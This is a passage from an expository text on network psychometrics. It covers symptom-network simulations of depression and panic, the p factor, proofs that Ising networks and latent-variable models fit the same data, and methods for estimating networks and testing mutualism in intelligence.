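Disorders that share symptoms may also occur together because the same symptoms are counted twice. In the DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual at the time, generalized anxiety required persistent worry plus three of six further symptoms. Those six included sleep problems, fatigue and poor concentration, so a depressed person with all three needed only the worry to receive a second diagnosis. In *The Small World of Psychopathology*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) built a network of the whole manual from the overlap between its symptom lists, and found that disorders closer together in the network occur together more often. Both bridge symptoms and double counting would produce this result. Data on which symptoms appear first would do more to distinguish the two explanations.

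### A simulated depression

Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues turned the theory into a simulation in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* (2016). Their data came from a study that interviewed 8,973 twins about which of 14 symptoms of depression they had had for at least five days during the past year. About 11 percent had had major depression that year.

The researchers fitted an Ising model, a network model for two-valued variables, to these yes-or-no answers. Each symptom in the model has a threshold, which is high if the symptom rarely appears when no others are present. Each pair of symptoms has a weight, which is positive if the two tend to occur together when the other twelve are held constant. The fitting method sets weak weights to zero.

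They then used these numbers to simulate a single person over time. At each step, symptom *i* receives the input

Aᵢ = c · Σⱼ WᵢⱼXⱼ + S

where Xⱼ is 1 if symptom *j* was active at the previous step and 0 if not, Wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two symptoms, *c* strengthens or weakens all the weights together, and *S* is stress. With a threshold of bᵢ, the probability that the symptom is active is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(bᵢ − Aᵢ))

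The probability is one half when the input equals the threshold, and it rises towards 1 as the input increases.

The first simulation had no stress and started with every symptom inactive. When *c* was .8, symptoms came and went, but no more than 7 of the 14 were ever active at once. At one point, all 7 disappeared within a short time although nothing in the model had changed, which the authors compare to spontaneous recovery. When *c* was 1.1, the network had worse episodes but still recovered. When *c* was 2, most or all symptoms soon became active and stayed that way. The authors suggest that strong links may explain depressions that begin for no apparent reason.

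### Why recovery takes less stress than onset

A five-symptom network is enough to explain what happens when stress rises and falls. In this example, each symptom has a threshold of 6, every pair has the same weight, and *c* is 1. The table gives the probability that a symptom is active at the next step.

| Stress | Other four inactive | Other four active, weights of 2 | Other four active, weights of .5 |
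|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .002 | .88 | .02 |
| 2 | .02 | .98 | .12 |
| 4 | .12 | .998 | .50 |

With weights of 2 and a stress of 2, the network tends to stay as it is. If no symptoms are active, each has a 2 percent chance of appearing. If all are active, each has a 98 percent chance of continuing. The network switches between these two states by chance once every few hundred steps on average.

If stress rises to 4, a healthy network soon enters an episode. At each step there is a 47 percent chance that at least one symptom will appear, and a single active symptom raises the probability of each of the others to .50. Lowering stress to 2 doesn't end the episode, because a network with all five symptoms active sustains itself at that level. At a stress of 0, all five symptoms have only a 53 percent chance of continuing together at each step. Once one of them lapses, each of the other four has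 only a 50 percent chance of continuing, and the episode usually ends within a few steps.

This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. At a stress of 2, a person who was well stays well and a person who was already ill stays ill. With weights of .5, hysteresis does not occur. Even if all five symptoms are active at a stress of 2, each has only a 12 percent chance of staying active, so the network returns to health on its own.

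Cramer and colleagues gradually raised the stress on their 14-symptom network from −15 to 15, on an arbitrary scale, and then lowered it again. In the weakly connected version, the number of symptoms rose and fell smoothly. The strongly connected version jumped from almost no symptoms to almost all at a stress of about 2, and recovered only when stress fell to about −4. Removing the stress would therefore not have been enough for recovery, because conditions had to become much better than neutral. Cramer and colleagues compare this to a person whose marital problems bring on a depression that persists after those problems are solved.

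The exact values are not very reliable. In the first simulation, the same network became depressed with no stress at all, so the figure of 2 probably depends partly on how quickly stress rises. The hysteresis is more robust, since stronger connections consistently produced more of it in simulations with different weights, thresholds and numbers of symptoms.

It is much less clear that real people have networks like these. The weights describe differences between twins over a year, while the simulation uses them as influences within one person from one moment to the next. Insomnia and fatigue could go together across people because some have small babies or chronic pain, and the size of that relationship need not match the effect of one bad night on one person. The authors say that findings from groups may not carry over to individuals. They also did not estimate *c* for anyone, so the simulation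 represents a vulnerable person by doubling the weights of the average network.

Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) note in *Network Psychometrics* that a common cause also leaves partial correlations between symptoms, so a common cause could have produced the twin data. In that case, the simulation would be treating correlations due to the common cause as influences between symptoms. The simulation therefore shows what follows if the network theory is true, but doesn't test whether it is.

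Finding hysteresis in patients would be better evidence, though not decisive, because a single underlying mood that reinforced itself would show it too. Hysteresis is also easy to confuse with a sharp response to stress. In *Modeling vulnerability and intervention targets in the Borderline Personality Disorder system*, a similar simulation of borderline personality disorder, even a weakly connected network jumped from no activity to high activity over a narrow range of stress. It came back down over the same range, so there was no hysteresis. For the same reason, *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* cautions that finding patients usually either well or severely depressed, and seldom in between, does not prove that there are two stable states.

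### A model of panic built from mechanisms

In *Advancing the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, Robinaugh, Haslbeck and Waldorp (2019) built a model of panic disorder from mechanisms that psychologists had already proposed, so they did not have to infer causes from survey correlations. At the model's centre is a vicious circle in which a person notices a racing heart, takes it as a sign of danger and becomes frightened, which makes the heart race faster.

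In Cui, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2026), *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology*, three variables are enough to produce attacks. They are arousal (*A*), perceived threat (*T*) and the body's own calming response (*H*). With the default values, the equations are

dA/dt = .5(T − H − A)

dT/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − h))) − T

dH/dt = .05(1/(1 + e^(−20(A − .4))) − .5H)

Time is in minutes, and random noise disturbs arousal. Threat raises arousal in direct proportion, but arousal raises threat along an S-shaped curve, so small fluctuations in heart rate don't cause alarm. Once arousal gets close to *h*, threat climbs steeply and the two drive each other up. The calming response changes a tenth as fast as arousal, so an attack lasts several minutes before this response can end it.

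The value of *h* depends on the arousal schema, which is how strongly the person believes that arousal is dangerous. When the schema is 0, arousal has to reach 1 to produce half of the maximum threat. At the default of .5, arousal has to reach only .5, and at the maximum of 1, only .25. People with a stronger belief therefore panic more easily. *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, the supplement to the final paper, gives the full equations.

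The belief changes from day to day, but only on days with enough fear. If the person escapes, the belief moves a quarter of the way towards the highest threat felt that day. With threat close to 1, a belief of .5 would rise to about .62. If the person stays, the belief falls by a tenth, so it takes about two such days to undo one escape. A strong belief also leads to avoidance, which reduces the natural variation in arousal by up to a third and keeps the person away from frightening situations. Avoidance therefore prevents some attacks, along with the experiences that would weaken the belief.

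The model reproduces differences in how prone people are to panic, the main features of panic attacks, the onset of panic disorder and the benefit of cognitive behavioural therapy. In the final version of the paper (2024), the authors tested it against five such phenomena. They concluded that it could explain the core ones, but that building it had exposed gaps in the evidence and shortcomings in theories of panic.

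The model succeeds partly because its developers designed it to. The verbal theory doesn't specify the shape of the curves, and according to Cui and colleagues, the developers tried several combinations and found only one that produced attacks. They also added the calming response to make the model behave as expected. The vicious circle can therefore explain panic attacks only if the curves have suitable shapes, and nobody has measured those curves in patients.

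The learning rules also have implausible consequences. A simulated person who has had no strong fear for ten years holds exactly the same belief as on the first day, and a doctor's reassurance has no effect unless the researcher changes the belief by hand. A rule for gradual forgetting could probably fix this. Several important parts of the model, including the belief and the calming response, are not symptoms in any diagnostic manual, which is a larger departure from Borsboom's theory. The model supports the idea of a self-sustaining system more than the idea that its components are symptoms.

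### The p factor

Disorders correlate with one another as symptoms do. People with more symptoms of anxiety also tend to have more symptoms of depression, addiction and psychosis, a pattern much like the positive manifold in intelligence. In 2014, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues extracted a general factor from the symptoms of people followed from birth into adulthood, and named it *p* by analogy with *g*. People with higher *p* scores had more difficulties in their lives and more mental illness in their families. If *p* is interpreted as a cause, it is a general liability to mental disorder, which would explain why researchers find so few causes specific to one diagnosis. Borsboom attributes the same finding to the absence of any central disease mechanism, so the finding does not favour either explanation.

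*The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, a 2023 paper, compares four ways to model p using 12 symptom counts. The first model has a single factor. The second has three correlated factors, for externalizing problems such as addiction and conduct disorder, internalizing problems such as anxiety, and thought disorders. The third puts p above these three factors, and the fourth treats p and the three as separate, uncorrelated influences. All four are latent-variable models, and none of them allows one disorder's symptoms to cause another's. The comparison can therefore help researchers choose among these models, but it cannot test p against a network.

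Riet van Bork and colleagues argued in 2017 that a well-fitting general factor does not establish a common cause. Symptoms that strengthen one another would also produce a general factor, as abilities do in the mutualism model. A person's score on that factor, called p, would then summarize how active the whole network is. Borsboom interprets narrower factors similarly, as groups of symptoms that are especially strongly linked.

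This argument shows that we cannot infer a common cause from good fit, but it is not evidence against one. The links between p and family history or later difficulties do not show whether there is a common cause either. A gene that affected only sleep could raise the risk of many disorders if poor sleep led to other symptoms, and p, like g, could predict later difficulties even if it were only a summary of symptoms.

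### Common biological causes and hybrid models

Some groups of psychiatric symptoms do have a common biological cause. General paresis, which causes delusions and dementia and was common in nineteenth-century asylums, turned out to be a late stage of syphilis. An underactive thyroid can cause fatigue, weight gain, poor concentration and low mood. Borsboom accepts that such cases exist but considers them few. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, a critical assessment of his approach, likewise finds little evidence for a neurobiological common cause of most disorders.

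*Comorbidity: Cognition and biology count!* (2010), a reply to the 2010 paper, makes a broader objection. It argues that networks of symptoms appear mainly in behaviour, while the core deficit commonly lies in cognition or the brain. An accurate network of symptoms might therefore still miss the core deficit. The objection is plausible for disorders where researchers can identify that deficit, but weak where they only expect to find one.

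Another reply, *Extending the network perspective on comorbidity* (2010), supports the network model but proposes adding latent causes to it. In such a hybrid model, a common cause acts on several symptoms, which also act on one another. The 2016 depression simulation already has this form, although the paper does not describe it that way. Stress enters the input of all 14 symptoms equally, which makes it their common cause. Borsboom's external field can also include factors that affect several symptoms.

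Hybrid models are probably closer to the truth than either pure model, since interaction can amplify a weak common influence, as it did in the mutualism model. But combining the two makes the network theory harder to refute. Borsboom allows a biological factor to be part of a symptom, part of a link between symptoms, or part of the external field, so almost any discovery about the brain would be consistent with the theory. To test the theory, researchers would have to say in advance which role a factor plays and how strong the links are.

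Symptoms with a known common cause offer one way to test whether symptoms also cause one another. If thyroid hormone were the only thing connecting a patient's fatigue, low mood and poor concentration, all three should fade once treatment had corrected its effects. If the symptoms also strongly reinforced one another, they could persist. Their persistence would be evidence for these links only if doctors could rule out a remaining effect of the illness itself.

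## Proofs that network and latent-variable models can fit the same data

The depression simulation took its weights from an Ising model of twins' answers, although a common cause could have produced the same answers. Psychometricians have proved that, for items with two possible answers, every Ising network has a matching latent-variable model that gives each pattern of answers exactly the same probability. This is called statistical equivalence, and it means no amount of such data could distinguish between the two models.

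### The Ising formula

Physicists first used the Ising model to explain how iron becomes a magnet. Each particle points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring particles tend to line up. In psychology the particles become items, with +1 for a yes or a correct answer and −1 for a no or an error. The model gives the probability of a whole pattern of answers:

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(Σᵢ τᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

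Here xᵢ is the answer to item *i*, exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets, and the second sum includes each pair of items once. A positive threshold τᵢ makes +1 more likely, and a negative one makes −1 more likely, whatever the other answers are. (The depression simulation used the opposite sign, so a high threshold there made a symptom rare.) The coupling ωᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between items *i* and *j*. The product xᵢxⱼ is +1 when the two answers agree and −1 when they differ, so a positive coupling makes agreement more likely. A coupling of zero means there is no edge.

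*Z* is the sum of the exponential over all possible patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number of patterns doubles with each added item, so fourteen symptoms have 16,384 patterns. Researchers therefore often avoid calculating *Z* and estimate the couplings by predicting each item from the others.

The depression simulation also coded symptoms as 0 and 1. According to *Interpreting the Ising Model* (2021), a model with this coding can be converted into a statistically equivalent one that uses −1 and +1, and vice versa. A coupling of .5 between items coded −1 and +1 becomes a weight of 2 between items coded 0 and 1, and the thresholds change to compensate. But the coding matters if someone changes the couplings without changing the thresholds. Doubling the weights makes every symptom more likely to be present under 0 and 1 coding, whereas under −1 and +1 coding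 with no thresholds, it raises the probabilities of all symptoms being present and all being absent equally.

### A network of three items

Suppose three items have no thresholds and a coupling of .5 between every pair. If all three answers agree, each of the three pairs adds .5 to the exponent, for a total of 1.5. If one answer differs, the pair that agrees adds .5 and the other two pairs each subtract .5, for a total of −.5.

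| Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Exponent | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.5 | 4.482 | .356 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −.5 | .607 | .048 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −.5 | .607 | .048 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −.5 | .607 | .048 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −.5 | .607 | .048 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −.5 | .607 | .048 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −.5 | .607 | .048 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 4.482 | .356 |

The fifth column adds up to 12.60, which is *Z*. Items 1 and 2 agree in four of the patterns, with a total probability of .807, and differ in the other four, with a total of .193. Because +1 and −1 are equally common, the correlation between the items is the difference between these two totals, .61.

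### Turning the network into a latent trait

The proof of equivalence has three steps, and this network is small enough to follow them with numbers. The first step rewrites the pairwise terms as the square of a sum. Let *s* be the total score, x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Squaring it gives

s² = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

The square of each answer is 1, so the three products in brackets add up to (s² − 3)/2. Multiplying by the coupling of .5 gives an exponent of s²/4 − 3/4. The −3/4 is the same for every pattern and cancels when we divide by *Z*, so a pattern's probability is proportional to exp(s²/4).

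The second step replaces this exponential of a square with an average. If θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance *v*, the average of exp(sθ) is exp(vs²/2), which equals exp(s²/4) when *v* is .5. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) credits this use of the formula to the mathematician Mark Kac, who applied it to magnets in 1968.

In the third step, exp(sθ) splits into exp(x₁θ) · exp(x₂θ) · exp(x₃θ), with one factor for each item and none for pairs. For any fixed value of θ, the answers are therefore independent, and

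P(xᵢ = +1 given θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−2θ))

This is the Rasch model, one of the simplest models in item response theory, and θ is its latent trait. A person has an 88 percent chance of answering +1 to each item if their θ is 1, and a 12 percent chance if it is −1. If the items had thresholds, these would become differences in how easy the items are.

The latent-variable form gives the same probabilities. When all answers agree, *s* is 3 or −3, and the average of exp(sθ) is e^(9/4), or 9.488. For the other six patterns, *s* is 1 or −1, and the average is e^(1/4), or 1.284. The averages for all eight patterns add up to 26.68. Dividing each average by this total gives .356 and .048, as in the table.

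Physicists had used Kac's formula on such networks without realizing that it contained a Rasch model. Psychometricians had studied the distribution of answers in this kind of Rasch model but had not recognized it as the physicists' model of a magnet.

Finding a variable that accounts for all the correlations among answers is not enough to establish a common cause. Marsman and colleagues show that the latent trait is normally distributed among people with the same answers. In the example, its mean is .5*s*, where *s* is the total score, and its variance is .5. A researcher could therefore wait until the test was over, halve each person's total score and add a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and variance .5. Among people with the same resulting value, the three answers would be independent, just as if that value had caused them. It cannot have caused them, because it was generated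 after the test.

### The shape of the trait

The matching trait is not normally distributed across the whole population. In the three-item example, its distribution has two peaks, near −1.3 and +1.3, because most people answer all three items the same way. If all couplings are equal and there are no thresholds, the distribution has two peaks when the coupling multiplied by the number of items exceeds 1.

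Item response models usually assume that the trait is normally distributed, so the match is less exact in practice than in the proof. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people answering 20 items in networks with equal couplings, then fitted a Rasch model with a normal trait. In the notation used here, the model fit well up to a coupling of about .054, and a statistical test rejected it at about .066 and above. At stronger couplings, a model whose trait distribution combined two overlapping normal curves fit much better.

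A two-peaked distribution therefore does not prove that a network produced the data. In *Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires*, Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026) found several peaks in the most polarizing of their eleven questionnaires. Their Ising-type models reproduced these peaks, while ordinary factor analysis did not. This is evidence against a normally distributed trait, but a latent-variable model with a more flexible trait distribution could presumably produce several peaks too.

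### How many traits a network needs

When couplings differ, a single squared sum is no longer enough. The couplings form a connection matrix, Ω, and mathematicians can split such a matrix into separate patterns of weights. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much it contributes. The pairwise terms then become

½ Σᵣ λᵣ(Σᵢ qᵢᵣxᵢ)²

where λᵣ is the eigenvalue of pattern *r* and qᵢᵣ is the weight of item *i* in it. Kac's formula turns each squared sum into a normal variable of its own, and a pattern with an eigenvalue of zero drops out. The number of latent traits is therefore the number of eigenvalues that are not zero.

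The formula works only if no eigenvalue of Ω is negative. We can meet this condition by changing the diagonal of Ω, which is arbitrary because an item multiplied by itself is always 1 and so adds the same amount to every exponent. In the three-item network, a diagonal of zeros gives eigenvalues of 1, −.5 and −.5. A diagonal of .5 raises each eigenvalue by .5, to 1.5, 0 and 0, which leaves one trait because only one eigenvalue is nonzero.

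Epskamp and colleagues give the example of a chain in which item 2 is coupled to items 1 and 3, but items 1 and 3 are not coupled to each other. With a suitable diagonal, the coupling matrix has eigenvalues of 1.41, .71 and 0, so the chain needs two traits. The first raises the chance of +1 on all three items, most of all on item 2. The second makes +1 more likely on item 1 and less likely on item 3. No other diagonal reduces the chain to one trait. With only one trait, each coupling would be the product of two items' loadings, so the missing coupling would require a loading of zero for item 1 or item 3. Neither loading can be zero, because both items are coupled to item 2. A psychologist would probably not propose the second trait, which serves to cancel the connection that the first creates between items 1 and 3.

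The arbitrary diagonal also makes the traits ambiguous. Setting the diagonal to 1 in the original three-item network gives eigenvalues of 2, .5 and .5, and therefore three traits, but the eight probabilities stay the same. Marsman and colleagues show that the main trait of a larger network can have very different loadings under different diagonals. The network determines the smallest number of traits needed, but the loadings mean little unless something other than the data settles the diagonal.

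### Sixteen tests, one factor and 120 edges

For continuous scores, the usual network model has an edge between two tests if their partial correlation, holding all the other tests constant, is nonzero. The psychologists Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger objected that such networks discard the variance the tests share. If they were right, data from a one-factor model would give a network with no edges, since the tests have only the factor in common.

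Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, prove that the network has every possible edge instead. Partial correlations come from the inverse of the covariance matrix. If λ is the list of loadings and each unique part has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix is λλᵀ + I, and its inverse is

I − λλᵀ/(1 + λᵀλ)

The entry for two tests can be zero only if one of them has a loading of zero and so does not measure the factor. In their example, the loadings are 1, .5 and .5. The first test correlates at .32 with each of the others, and these two correlate at .20. The corresponding partial correlations are .27 and .11, which are smaller but well above zero.

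If *n* tests all correlate at *r*, every partial correlation is

r/(1 + (n − 2)r)

For 16 tests correlating at .51, as in the mutualism simulation, the partial correlation between any two tests given the others is .51/8.14, or .063. The same data therefore fit both a one-factor model in which every test loads .71 and a network with 120 edges of .063. With a hundred tests the edges would be .01, and with infinitely many they would be zero, because the remaining tests would determine the factor exactly.

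### Why edges are not causal strengths

An edge of .063 looks like a fair estimate of the simulation's causal links of .05, but the closeness is a coincidence. If all links have a strength of *m*, inverting the mutualism model's covariance matrix gives a partial correlation of

(2m − 14m²)/(1 + 15m²)

The 2*m* term contributes .10 because each process in the pair affects the other. The 14*m*² term subtracts .035 and comes from holding constant the 14 other processes, all of which both members of the pair support. To see why it is negative, suppose that memory and vocabulary both help reading. Among children who read equally well, those with weaker memories will tend to have larger vocabularies.

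| Causal link | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| .03 | .14 | .047 |
| .04 | .26 | .056 |
| .05 | .51 | .063 |
| .06 | .87 | .066 |

Doubling the causal link from .03 to .06 makes the correlation about six times larger but raises the partial correlation by only 40 percent. With 16 equally correlated tests, the partial correlation cannot exceed 1/15, or .067, however high the plain correlation is. An edge can even appear between processes with no causal link. If two unrelated processes each support a third with a strength of .5, their correlation is zero, but their partial correlation is −.2 when the third is controlled for.

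Edges also depend on what else the researchers measured. If they drop item 3 from the three-item Ising network, the coupling between items 1 and 2 rises from .5 to .72, because it now includes the influence that passed through item 3. If they drop the middle item of a chain with couplings of .5 and no thresholds, a coupling of .22 appears between the two ends. In a latent-variable model, by contrast, removing an item leaves the loadings of the others unchanged. The dependence of edges on the items measured is a weakness of symptom networks as causal maps, because no questionnaire covers every relevant symptom.

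### Three readings of one distribution

Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, add a common-effect explanation to the common-cause and network explanations. In the common-cause explanation, a latent trait produces the answers. In the network, or reciprocal-effect, explanation, the items influence one another. In the common-effect explanation, the items are unrelated in the population but jointly influence whether a person ends up in the data. Kruis and Maris prove that all three can fit the same data, first for networks whose couplings are all equal and then for any Ising model.

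The three-item example can illustrate the last of these. Suppose the answers are independent, like three fair coin flips, but researchers see only people to whom some event has happened. The event happens to everyone whose three answers agree and to anyone else with a probability of .135 (e⁻²), which comes to 35 percent of people overall. Among those people, each pattern has exactly the probability given in the table above, so the items correlate at .61 because of how the sample was selected.

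Online reviews might work somewhat like this, if people who love or hate everything about a product are more likely to write one. Clinics usually don't work this way. Marsman and colleagues point out that if each symptom simply adds to the chance of a diagnosis, the symptoms will correlate negatively among diagnosed patients. The common-effect reading is also implausible for the positive manifold in samples that represent a whole population, because those samples involve no such selection.

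How researchers interpret an awkward result can depend on which reading they choose. Kruis and Maris imagine that managers answer some items on a personality questionnaire differently from other people with the same trait level. In the common-cause reading, those items are biased. In the network reading, a variable may be missing. In the common-effect reading, the items measure qualities that help people become managers, so the difference is informative. Kruis and Maris conclude that these are three interpretations of one model. That is true if a model is only a distribution of answers, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which of the three processes took place.

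Different latent-variable models can also fit the same data. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) considers two latent factors, one of which affects the other over time. At equilibrium, a single factor is enough to describe data from one occasion. The proof seems to require that one component lasts indefinitely while the other fades, which is a strong assumption. If it holds, finding one factor is not good evidence that only one exists, although finding two is good evidence that there is more than one.

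### Networks that no single factor can match

The equivalence always allows as many latent traits as the network needs. If a theory says that there is only one, the data can contradict it. van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, prove that in a one-factor model a partial correlation is always closer to zero than the plain correlation between the same two tests. For tests with loadings λ₁ and λ₂, it is

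λ₁λ₂(1 − K)/√((1 − λ₁²K)(1 − λ₂²K))

*K* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the other tests together predict the factor. For the 16 tests it is .94. The numerator is the plain correlation multiplied by 1 − *K*. The denominator is less than 1 but stays above 1 − *K* because squared loadings are below 1. The partial correlation is therefore closer to zero than the plain correlation, but it has the same sign and is never exactly zero.

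A network of four tests arranged in a ring breaks these rules. Suppose each test has a partial correlation of .4 with its two neighbours and zero with the test opposite. Neighbours then correlate at .59 and opposite tests at .47. These correlations are all positive, so there is still a general factor, but the zero partial correlations between opposite tests are impossible under a one-factor model.

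Spearman's proportional pattern also fails in the ring. There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and under one factor the product of the two pairs' correlations is the same for all three. In the ring, the product is .35 for the two divisions that pair neighbours and .22 for the one that pairs opposites. An Ising ring of four items has an equivalent latent-variable model, but that model needs at least three traits.

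*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that two equivalent models need not be equally plausible, because a restriction that makes sense in one can be arbitrary in the other. In a network, a missing edge may mean that two symptoms don't affect each other directly, but in the equivalent latent-variable model, the effects of several traits have to cancel exactly for no apparent reason. Conversely, a single factor is a simple idea, but the equivalent network requires an explanation of why 120 edges follow a strict pattern. The paper identifies three predictions about plain and partial correlations that differ between sparse networks (those with many missing edges) and one-factor models, and proposes a test that compares how likely the data are under each model.

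This argument is convincing for sparse networks, but it does not apply to mutualism when all links are equal, because no edges are missing. A test of this kind could therefore reject a sparse network in favour of one factor without providing evidence against mutualism.

Estimation can also create the sparseness researchers are looking for. Many studies use the lasso, which sets weak edges to exactly zero. It can easily remove edges of .063, so a true one-factor model could yield a network with missing edges that look real. Epskamp and colleagues recommend letting the data influence the choice of method. They simulated 500 people answering ten items, once from two correlated factors and once from a sparse network, and chose the method that best predicted held-out answers. This was ridge regression, which shrinks edges without removing them, for the factor data and close to a pure lasso for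 the network data. These results match what the theory predicts, though they come from only one simulated data set of each kind.

*Generalized Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, 2016) combines network and latent-variable models, either by connecting latent variables in a network or by adding direct links between items to a factor model. Its search methods recovered these structures adequately in simulations. Statisticians have since extended the correspondence between networks and latent variables to items with several ordered answers, and have built closely related models of both kinds for repeated measurements. Adding unobserved units to the Ising formula gives the Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network.

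### Same distribution, different causes

The Ising formula does not determine what would happen if somebody changed one of the items. In the three-item example, 81 percent of people who answer +1 to item 1 also answer +1 to item 2, whichever reading is correct. The eight probabilities do not determine how many would do so if an experimenter had made them answer +1 to item 1. Answers to item 2 should shift if the items influence one another, but should stay the same if a latent trait causes all three. Physicists know from the theory of magnetism, not from the formula, that turning one particle in a magnet affects its neighbours. Marsman and colleagues stress that psychologists need comparable grounds, such as experiments or observations of patients, before they treat edges as causes.

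Insomnia may cause bags under the eyes while feelings of worthlessness do not, but this difference fits both the network and common-cause accounts. Epskamp and colleagues point out that a common cause explains where symptoms come from without limiting the effects each symptom can have afterward. Events that act directly on only one symptom are more useful for distinguishing the accounts. Researchers could also try to weaken a link between symptoms, for instance by helping people with insomnia to worry less about it. If a common cause alone explains the correlations, there is no such link to weaken.

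Both a network model and a latent-variable model can still describe the scores collected after an experiment, so an experiment can only test particular causal accounts stated in advance. Marsman and colleagues add that changing one item will not distinguish a network account from a latent-variable account if items can affect the latent variable. For example, if a week of bad sleep can deepen an underlying depression, which then lowers self-esteem, the effect will spread from one symptom to another just as it would in a network.

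## Surveys and test batteries taken at one time

Because of these equivalences, data collected at one time can provide evidence against only particular versions of each account, such as a single g factor or a network with many missing edges. Most published tests still use such data because surveying people once is much cheaper than following them for years.

### Estimating a network

For continuous scores, a program inverts the covariance matrix and rescales the result to get the partial correlations. For yes-or-no symptoms, it uses logistic regression to predict each symptom from all the others. This gives two estimates for each edge, which the program usually averages. For the edge between insomnia and fatigue, for example, one estimate comes from the regression predicting insomnia and the other from the regression predicting fatigue.

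Estimated partial correlations are almost never exactly zero, so the raw network has an edge between every pair of variables. Many of these estimates are too imprecise to interpret. With 500 people and 16 tests, an estimate of .063 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.03 to .15.

The usual remedy is the lasso, which chooses the edges that maximize

fit − penalty × (sum of the absolute edge weights)

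In the simplest case, where the predictors are uncorrelated, a penalty of .08 moves every estimate .08 closer to zero and sets any estimate smaller than that to zero. An estimate of .20 becomes .12, and one of .063 becomes zero. The program tries many penalties and keeps the network that best balances fit against the number of edges.

Borsboom (2022), in *Possible Futures for Network Psychometrics*, defends this as a more open and orderly way to explore data than the common habit of adjusting a factor model by hand until it fits. But he thinks psychological networks are unlikely to be sparse, and the lasso works best when they are. Fried, van Borkulo and Epskamp (2020), in *On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics*, write that when the true network has many edges, the lasso also produces more false edges than researchers once believed.

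A missing edge in a lasso network is especially easy to misread, because the two symptoms may be unrelated once the others are held constant, or the sample may have been too small to detect a relation. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* points out that current versions of the lasso cannot tell these cases apart.

Bayesian methods can measure the evidence both for and against an edge. For each edge they calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well networks with the edge and networks without it predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the edge exists as if it doesn't. Someone who initially gave the edge a 50 percent chance of existing should now give it a 91 percent chance. A factor of 1/10 is equally strong evidence against the edge, and researchers usually treat anything between 1/3 and 3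 as inconclusive. Bayesian methods can also average over many possible networks. In a reanalysis of data on post-traumatic stress, *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* found great uncertainty about the network as a whole but good evidence for some of its parts.

Very weak edges are hard to detect with Bayesian methods, though. Suppose an edge's true value is .063 and the estimate is exactly right. A common approximation to the Bayes factor favours no edge by about 8 to 1 with 500 people, is inconclusive with 1,800, and favours the edge by about 7 to 1 with 3,000. This matters for research on intelligence because the mutualism simulation with equal links implies edges of this size.

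Researchers can also discard the extra information. *Pre-treatment consent framing shapes how laypeople evaluate CBT*, a comparison of people in China and the United States, kept an edge only if its Bayes factor was above 10 and set the others to zero. The edges missing from the resulting network again include both those that are probably absent and those that are uncertain.

### Gignac's tests of mutualism

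If mutualism is right, the g factor should be weak in early childhood and then strengthen. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, looked for this change in test scores from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. He measured the strength of g with omega hierarchical, the share of variance in total scores that comes from the general factor.

Omega rose slightly between the ages of 2.5 and about 10. But omega depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they reflect g, and the age groups had taken different numbers of subtests. If every test loads .6 on g and the tests share nothing else, four tests give an omega of .69 and ten give .85. When Gignac looked at the average loading instead, much or all of the rise seemed to come from the difference in the number of subtests. He concluded that the data failed to confirm mutualism.

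The result counts against the model but does not refute it, since correlations could have formed before age 2.5. However, that would require even faster development than in the simulation with links of .065, where the final correlations were already close to 1.

His other test, from 2016, used the group factors within a test battery, such as verbal and spatial ability. If g causes them, they should be uncorrelated once g is held constant. Gignac argued that mutual support would leave some positive correlations between them, because many separate interactions would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern as a single factor. He found no such residual correlations in several data sets and took this as evidence against mutualism.

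Van der Maas and Kan (2016), in *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"*, used simulations to show that the premise was wrong. The four-group simulation from 2006 shows why. Its links are .08 within groups and .02 between them, so the resting-state formula implies that every pair of group factors correlates at .50. A general factor on which each group factor loads .71 reproduces all six correlations, leaving no residuals.

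That example works because all the links between groups are equal. Suppose instead that verbal and reasoning abilities support each other with links of .04, memory and speed do the same, and all other links between groups are .01. The correlations between group factors are then .73 for the two strongly linked pairs and .32 for the other four, a pattern no single factor can reproduce. Gignac's finding therefore seems to rule out versions of mutualism with links this uneven, though it does not refute mutualism itself. This constraint matters because van der Maas and colleagues themselves doubt that all links are equal.

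### Factor models against networks on the Wechsler tests

The most direct comparisons use the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), a standard battery of 15 subtests that its manual groups under four factors: verbal ability, perceptual organization, working memory and processing speed. As with the p factor, researchers can let these factors correlate freely (the measurement model), put a general factor above them (the higher-order model) or treat the general factor and the four specific factors as uncorrelated influences on the subtests (the bifactor model).

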